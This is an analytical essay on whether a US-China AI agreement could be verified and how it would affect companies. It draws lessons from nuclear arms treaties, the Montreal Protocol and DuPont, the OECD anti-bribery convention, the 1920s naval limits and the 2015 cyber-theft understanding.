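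Commercial value is a bigger problem. A missile in a silo earns nothing, and scrapping it saves money on maintenance and crews. A more capable AI model could earn billions of dollars, so halting its development would cost the developer income and the country tax revenue.

Nuclear power raised a smaller version of the same problem. Countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The nuclear-armed countries reassured them by volunteering their own commercial plants for inspection, though the treaty didn't require it. The United States could similarly offer to open its own data centres to the same inspections it asked of China. That would address fears of unequal treatment, but it wouldn't replace income that the AI industries in both countries lost.

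AI is also harder to separate from civilian life than missiles are. Enriched uranium is a closer comparison, because the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can, with some rearranging, make material for bombs. But enriching uranium leaves tiny particles that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth, sometimes years later. As Baker notes, nothing comparable reveals that a data centre has trained a forbidden model.

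The speed of AI development makes agreement harder still. The IAEA inspects nuclear material every one, three or 12 months, depending on how quickly a country could turn that kind of material into a weapon. Critics say modern centrifuges have already made some of those intervals too long. AI inspectors would face this problem constantly. If compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, it would double 30 times in the 15 years between SALT I and the INF Treaty. Such growth may not last that long, but an AI agreement with fixed limits could be out of date before its first review.

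An agreement to withdraw existing AI models would be very hard to enforce because models can be copied. Under the missile treaties, inspectors could watch a crew cut up a missile and know that it was gone, but when a company deletes a model, they can't be sure that nobody has kept a copy. Models are more like biological weapons in this respect, since a laboratory can regrow a large stock of bacteria from a small sample.

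Unlike software, chips can't be downloaded, and the industry that makes the best ones is much more concentrated than the nuclear industry, where uranium mines and processing plants are spread across many countries. Scher and Thiergart consider tracking chips and their supply chain more reliable than searching for secret data centres. This concentration is the clearest reason an AI agreement could be easier to check than a nuclear one, though the advantage would shrink if the chip industry became less concentrated.

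Two governments could cover most of the AI frontier, and Gan points out that rivals cooperate more easily when there are few of them and they have a large shared stake. That advantage may not last if a third country grows stronger. As China grew stronger, the United States became unwilling to accept limits under New START that China didn't share.

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian replied that Chinese and American nuclear forces were "not on the same level at all", so asking China to join the talks was neither fair nor reasonable. The United States and Russia each have about 4,000 warheads. If Beijing sees AI in the same way, it will reject any agreement that keeps it behind the United States. Unequal limits might be one way around this. In SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted different numbers of launchers to balance their different strengths, and an AI agreement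 might similarly let China add more compute than the United States. But after SALT I, the US Senate insisted that future agreements set roughly equal limits, and it would probably be no more generous towards China.

### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

Some researchers think that nuclear arms control makes AI agreements look easier to verify than they are. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, which trained experts can check independently against objective standards. There is no comparable way to detect harmful behaviour by an AI model before it happens. An inspector can count the warheads on a missile, for example, but can't measure as objectively how likely a model is to deceive its users. Researchers are trying to understand what goes on inside models, but their methods don't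 yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

Baker's study, done mainly under contract for OpenAI, suggests that inspectors could check the hardware instead of the model's behaviour. Baker argues that, where AI training needs thousands of specialised chips, good preparation would reduce the main difficulties to ones that nuclear negotiators overcame. For example, owners may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. Baker also estimates that inspections would cost about as much as, or less than, those countries already accept under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022.

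This reply depends on secure and affordable ways to check what chips are doing, which engineers haven't finished developing. It also works only for some agreements. The nuclear comparison would be useful if the two countries limited the size of training runs, because inspectors would be checking physical equipment, but an agreement that every model must be safe would leave inspectors with the whole measurement problem.

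A more basic objection is that nuclear rivals reached a point where more weapons gained them little. By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, and American officials thought that adding to their arsenal would not make the country safer. A cap therefore did little to reduce either side's security. AI developers have not reached that point, because a better model can still bring more customers, faster research and perhaps military power. On this view, asking them to stop is more like asking the United States to halt its nuclear programme in 1944 than like SALT I.

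Supporters of an agreement can answer that advanced AI endangers even the winner of the race. But leaders negotiated the nuclear treaties after Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis had made the danger obvious, whereas the worst dangers of advanced AI are still predictions.

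## Have agreements between states eased competition between companies?

Agreements between states have sometimes eased companies' fear that restraint at home would reward rivals abroad. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 did this best, partly because the largest makers of ozone-destroying chemicals expected to profit from selling replacements. A convention against bribery worked less well, because it left out important competitors and many members barely enforced it. After a naval treaty ended American shipbuilders' battleship orders, three of the companies paid a lobbyist who worked against further limits.

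### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

Companies once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 two chemists suggested that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The American company DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs. It promised to stop making them if credible research showed a serious threat, but it also lobbied against early limits.

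The United States restricted CFCs in aerosols in the 1970s, while European governments let producers such as ICI and Atochem keep selling them. In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) estimate that American manufacturers lost about 20% of the world market. The lost sales left them with too many factories, and the real price of CFCs stayed flat for more than a decade. American AI developers warn of a similar loss if they have to follow rules that Chinese companies don't.

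DuPont spent about $70 million in the late 1970s looking for less harmful alternatives to CFCs, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005). But it stopped funding the research in the early 1980s, because the substitutes cost more and customers wouldn't switch while they could still buy CFCs. DuPont (1986) later estimated that companies could introduce alternatives in volume within about five years if they had the right incentives.

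In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year DuPont's scientists concluded that rising CFC production would thin the layer significantly, and one of its managers thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. In September 1986 the company publicly supported international limits. It could expect American rules anyway, and a treaty would bind its European rivals too. Its support depended on assurances from American officials that the treaty would give those rivals no advantage.

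DuPont also expected to profit. The substitutes were forecast to cost five to ten times as much as the two main CFCs. At five times the price, revenue would double even if the quantity sold fell by 60%. Few companies could afford the new factories, so there would be less competition. Customers could bear the increase because CFCs were only a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required members to halve CFC production by about the end of the century. Members also had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of its taking effect, so countries that stayed out couldn't sell to customers in member countries. In 1990 the members agreed to end production by 2000, with more time for developing countries, and set up a fund to help those countries pay for the change. Both the fund and the trade rules encouraged countries to join,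 so it is hard to say how much each contributed. By 2010 the world had phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*.

The chemical companies kept competing, but now over how quickly they could replace CFCs. In 1988 nobody expected large-scale production of a leading CFC substitute for use in refrigerators before 1993. A year later DuPont said it would start in 1990, ahead of ICI. Meanwhile, as Falkner describes, producers jointly tested the new chemicals for toxicity. AI developers could share testing for dangerous abilities while competing to sell models that pass.

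Not every company gained. Small producers, especially in developing countries, couldn't compete in the new markets. DuPont also struggled, because electronics companies switched to cleaning methods that needed no CFC-like chemical, and Congress taxed the extra profits from scarcer CFCs. Some substitutes turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, and about 30 years later DuPont and Honeywell supported limits on those too. *Chemical Companies on Board with International Coolant Limits* suggests that such companies wanted to limit cheaper competition, sell their own alternatives, or both.

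### The convention against foreign bribery

In 1977 the United States passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which banned its companies from bribing foreign officials. American companies complained that foreign rivals could still win contracts with bribes, and US officials enforced the law only weakly for two decades. In 1988 Congress asked the president to seek an agreement on bribery within the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A 1998 Senate report, quoted in *Pattern or Paranoia* (2026), said foreign competitors had "continued to pay bribes without fear of penalty".

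The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997 requires its members to make foreign bribery a crime. American officials stepped up enforcement of their own law against foreign bribery only after the convention was concluded. This supports the idea that a deal with China might matter most for its effect on American law. It also suggests that passing an AI safety law may not be enough, since officials could enforce it weakly as long as companies can say it helps China.

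*Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes* (Crippa, Malesky and Picci, 2026) tests whether the convention reduced bribery or moved it to other companies. The working paper covers 1,445 alleged cases from 2000 to 2019, but the test uses only the 658 that another country had pursued first, because a country that investigates its own companies vigorously will uncover more bribery. It examines what happened after a company's home country entered a stricter stage of peer review, which began in 2010. Members enforced 259 cases in the five years before 2010 and 641 in the five years from 2010.

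Companies from countries under stricter review then bribed less relative to companies from other countries. The gap widened most where they competed closely, which suggests that companies from the other countries paid more bribes to exploit their rivals' restraint. The table gives the estimates as cases a year for every 1,000 pairs of home and foreign countries.

| Competition from unbound companies | Total change in the gap | Bound companies bribing less | Unbound companies bribing more |
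|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Medium | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| High | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

Where competition was highest, the increase in bribery among unbound companies was nearly twice the reduction among bound ones. But Crippa and colleagues calculated the last two columns by assuming that bound companies cut bribery equally in every market. If bound companies cut it more where competition was high, the increase among unbound companies was smaller than estimated.

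An AI rule that bound only American developers would run the same risk, because their closest foreign competitors are Chinese. If an agreement included China, the companies left out would mostly be further behind, so restraint would probably shift less business to them.

The convention may cover a smaller share of world exports than it once did. *The OECD Anti Bribery Convention Changing the Currents of Trade* (2024) put the signatories' share at more than 75%. The OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting* (2026) puts the share of the current 47 countries at over two-thirds. Transparency International notes that China, the world's largest exporter, isn't a party.

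Enforcement is also uneven. Sixteen of the 46 parties have never reported punishing anyone for foreign bribery, according to the OECD. The United States took part in all 31 cases that countries settled jointly between December 2008 and March 2026, Anticor.world (2026) reports. The United States has also often penalised foreign companies, so rivals from countries with lax enforcement, or from outside the convention, couldn't always escape punishment.

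In February 2025, President Trump revived the old complaint that the 1977 Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) makes American companies less competitive, and paused most enforcement of it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores American Competitiveness and Security in FCPA Enforcement* (2025) said new guidance should promote American competitiveness. Prosecutors resumed work in June under guidelines that made protecting American companies' competitiveness a priority, according to Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026).

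McBride points out in *The State Of FCPA Enforcement* that the Justice Department's list of corporate cases, last updated in July 2026, showed only one dated that year. Nephew (2026) argues in *A Year Later* that the pause and staff cuts weakened American enforcement. A president could undercut an AI agreement in the same way, by telling officials to stop enforcing the law that implements it.

### Battleships, cruisers and William Shearer

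In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which stopped most battleship building for ten years. The United States cancelled 11 unfinished battleships and battlecruisers and turned two more into aircraft carriers. American shipyards lost these orders, but British and Japanese yards lost orders too.

The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so navies ordered more of them. In 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva to negotiate a limit. They failed, largely because Britain wanted many small cruisers and the United States wanted fewer, larger ones.

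Two years later the public learned that three American shipbuilders had paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, in connection with the conference. He sued them for $257,655 he said they still owed him, according to Time's *National Affairs*. President Hoover said it was against the public interest for companies with money at stake in warships to campaign secretly for larger armaments.

The president of one shipbuilder told the Senate that the companies had paid Shearer about $46,750 but hadn't authorised him to join the fight over cruisers, according to Papers Past's *Shipbuilding Firms*, a news report from the time. Shearer had reportedly claimed to have spent a six-figure sum to "break up" the conference. Papers Past's *Naval Propagandist* records that under questioning he said he didn't claim to have broken it up. Papers Past's *American Shipbuilders* reports that he had also written to one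 of the companies, claiming that a secret British document he had obtained influenced a bill to build 15 cruisers.

The conference would probably have failed even without Shearer, and the same three countries agreed on cruiser limits in London in 1930. But the affair shows that companies can oppose an agreement cheaply. One cruiser cost more than $10 million, over 200 times what the shipbuilders said they had paid Shearer.

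American shipbuilders also spent $143,000 lobbying for a 1928 law that supported merchant shipping, about three times what they paid Shearer. Companies may be less resistant to limits on one product if governments help them sell another.

### The 2015 understanding on commercial hacking

In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies an advantage. American companies had complained for years that Chinese hackers stole their designs. The agreement didn't cover ordinary spying, and it had no inspectors.

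The security company FireEye counted 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups it suspected were based in China. Of these break-ins, 182 were at American organisations. The monthly number fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). But FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) places the start of the decline in mid-2014, more than a year before the understanding.

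American pressure may explain some of the early fall in Chinese cyberattacks. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with stealing commercial secrets, and in 2015 it prepared sanctions shortly before Xi's visit. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and punishing officials who used state resources for their own ends, which may also have contributed. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* mentions another theory, that purely commercial theft had never been a priority for China's central government, which would mean Xi gave up little by agreeing to stop it.

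The fall may also have been smaller than it appeared. One sceptic told The Christian Science Monitor that the sample was small. The Council on Foreign Relations' *US-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* suggests that hackers may have become harder to detect or moved to other targets. It cites a report that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. That June, an American official told Fortune (2016) that the government wasn't ready to say China was fully complying.

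Any improvement was brief. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two men with hacking dozens of companies on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security, and American officials accused China of breaking its promise. China denied the accusation. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so Beijing had less to gain from keeping relations calm.

A similar promise about AI could cover government hackers who steal a model's parameters, but not a private company that copies a rival's model through distillation without government support, as Anthropic accused Chinese developers of doing.

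### Does AI meet the conditions that helped?

These cases suggest that an agreement eases competition most when it binds a company's main rivals, penalises outsiders and is enforced similarly everywhere. It also helps if companies have something else to sell and some of them expect to gain from the rule.

A US-China agreement would meet the first condition fairly well if both governments turned it into domestic rules, since few close competitors would remain outside those rules.

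Penalising outsiders would be harder for AI than it was for CFCs. The two governments could require any company selling AI in their markets to pass the agreed tests, wherever it was based. That would work for models the company hosts itself. But customs officers, who can stop a cylinder of CFCs at a port, can't stop people from downloading an open-weight model. Governments could still forbid cloud companies from running untested models, which would keep those models away from most large customers.

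Uneven enforcement is a serious risk, because each government would be tempted to go easy on its own leading companies. OECD members try to prevent this by reviewing one another, and no single country can block a critical report. A US-China review would have only two members, so there would be no neutral majority to settle disagreements. Each government could publish its own findings about the other, but companies might dismiss them as political. Outside experts acceptable to both governments would help.

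Whether AI developers have a substitute depends on what the agreement limits. If it prohibited models that help people make biological weapons, a company could sell a model with that ability removed or blocked, and most customers wouldn't notice. If it limited general capability, companies would have nothing equivalent to offer. Refrigerator makers didn't care which chemical provided the cooling, but AI customers pay more for a more capable model. Developers could sell specialised products instead, though these may not replace the lost income.

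The same distinction affects who would support an agreement. The table compares two possible ones.

| | Compulsory safety tests before release | A shared halt to larger training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to gain | Developers that already test thoroughly, and testing companies | Developers with the best existing models |
| Likely to lose | Small developers, and those that rely on fast releases | Chip makers, and developers trying to catch up |
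| Likely to lobby against it | Companies that think the tests are slow or favour large rivals | Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China |

These are inferences from the companies' interests, and some companies might behave differently. A halt could even save leading developers money. According to Gan, at least 73% of one developer's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If a halt let the developer halve that spending, its compute bill would fall by more than a third, and no rival could use the time to train a better model. But investors have bought shares in these companies partly because they expect much more capable models, so they might oppose a halt even if it raised profits at first.

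Nvidia and Huawei resemble the shipbuilders of the 1920s because a long halt would reduce demand for their chips. Nvidia's chief executive has already lobbied against limits on sales to China. Huawei could argue that a halt would slow China's progress towards ending its reliance on American chips.

Most Chinese developers would also have reason to object, since a halt would leave them behind their American rivals, who have more money to cover a long testing period. Little is publicly known about how Chinese developers lobby Beijing, so the effect of their objections is hard to predict.

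Officials have reason to be suspicious when large companies ask for regulation, but DuPont's self-interest didn't make the CFC phase-out a bad policy. Maxwell and Briscoe recommend looking for coalitions of "the green and the greedy", in which some companies gain from a rule that also serves the public. Governments can limit the companies' gains, as Congress did with its tax on scarcer CFCs, and could also pay for small AI developers' tests.

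The United States restricted aerosols and foreign bribery before it had an international agreement, which gave American companies a reason to want their foreign rivals bound as well. An American AI safety law might similarly lead developers to support a deal with China. But the chemical companies lost a fifth of their market, and the bribery law went largely unenforced for 20 years. American AI developers are about half a year ahead of their Chinese rivals, so they could follow a modest testing rule during negotiations but could not sustain a long halt.
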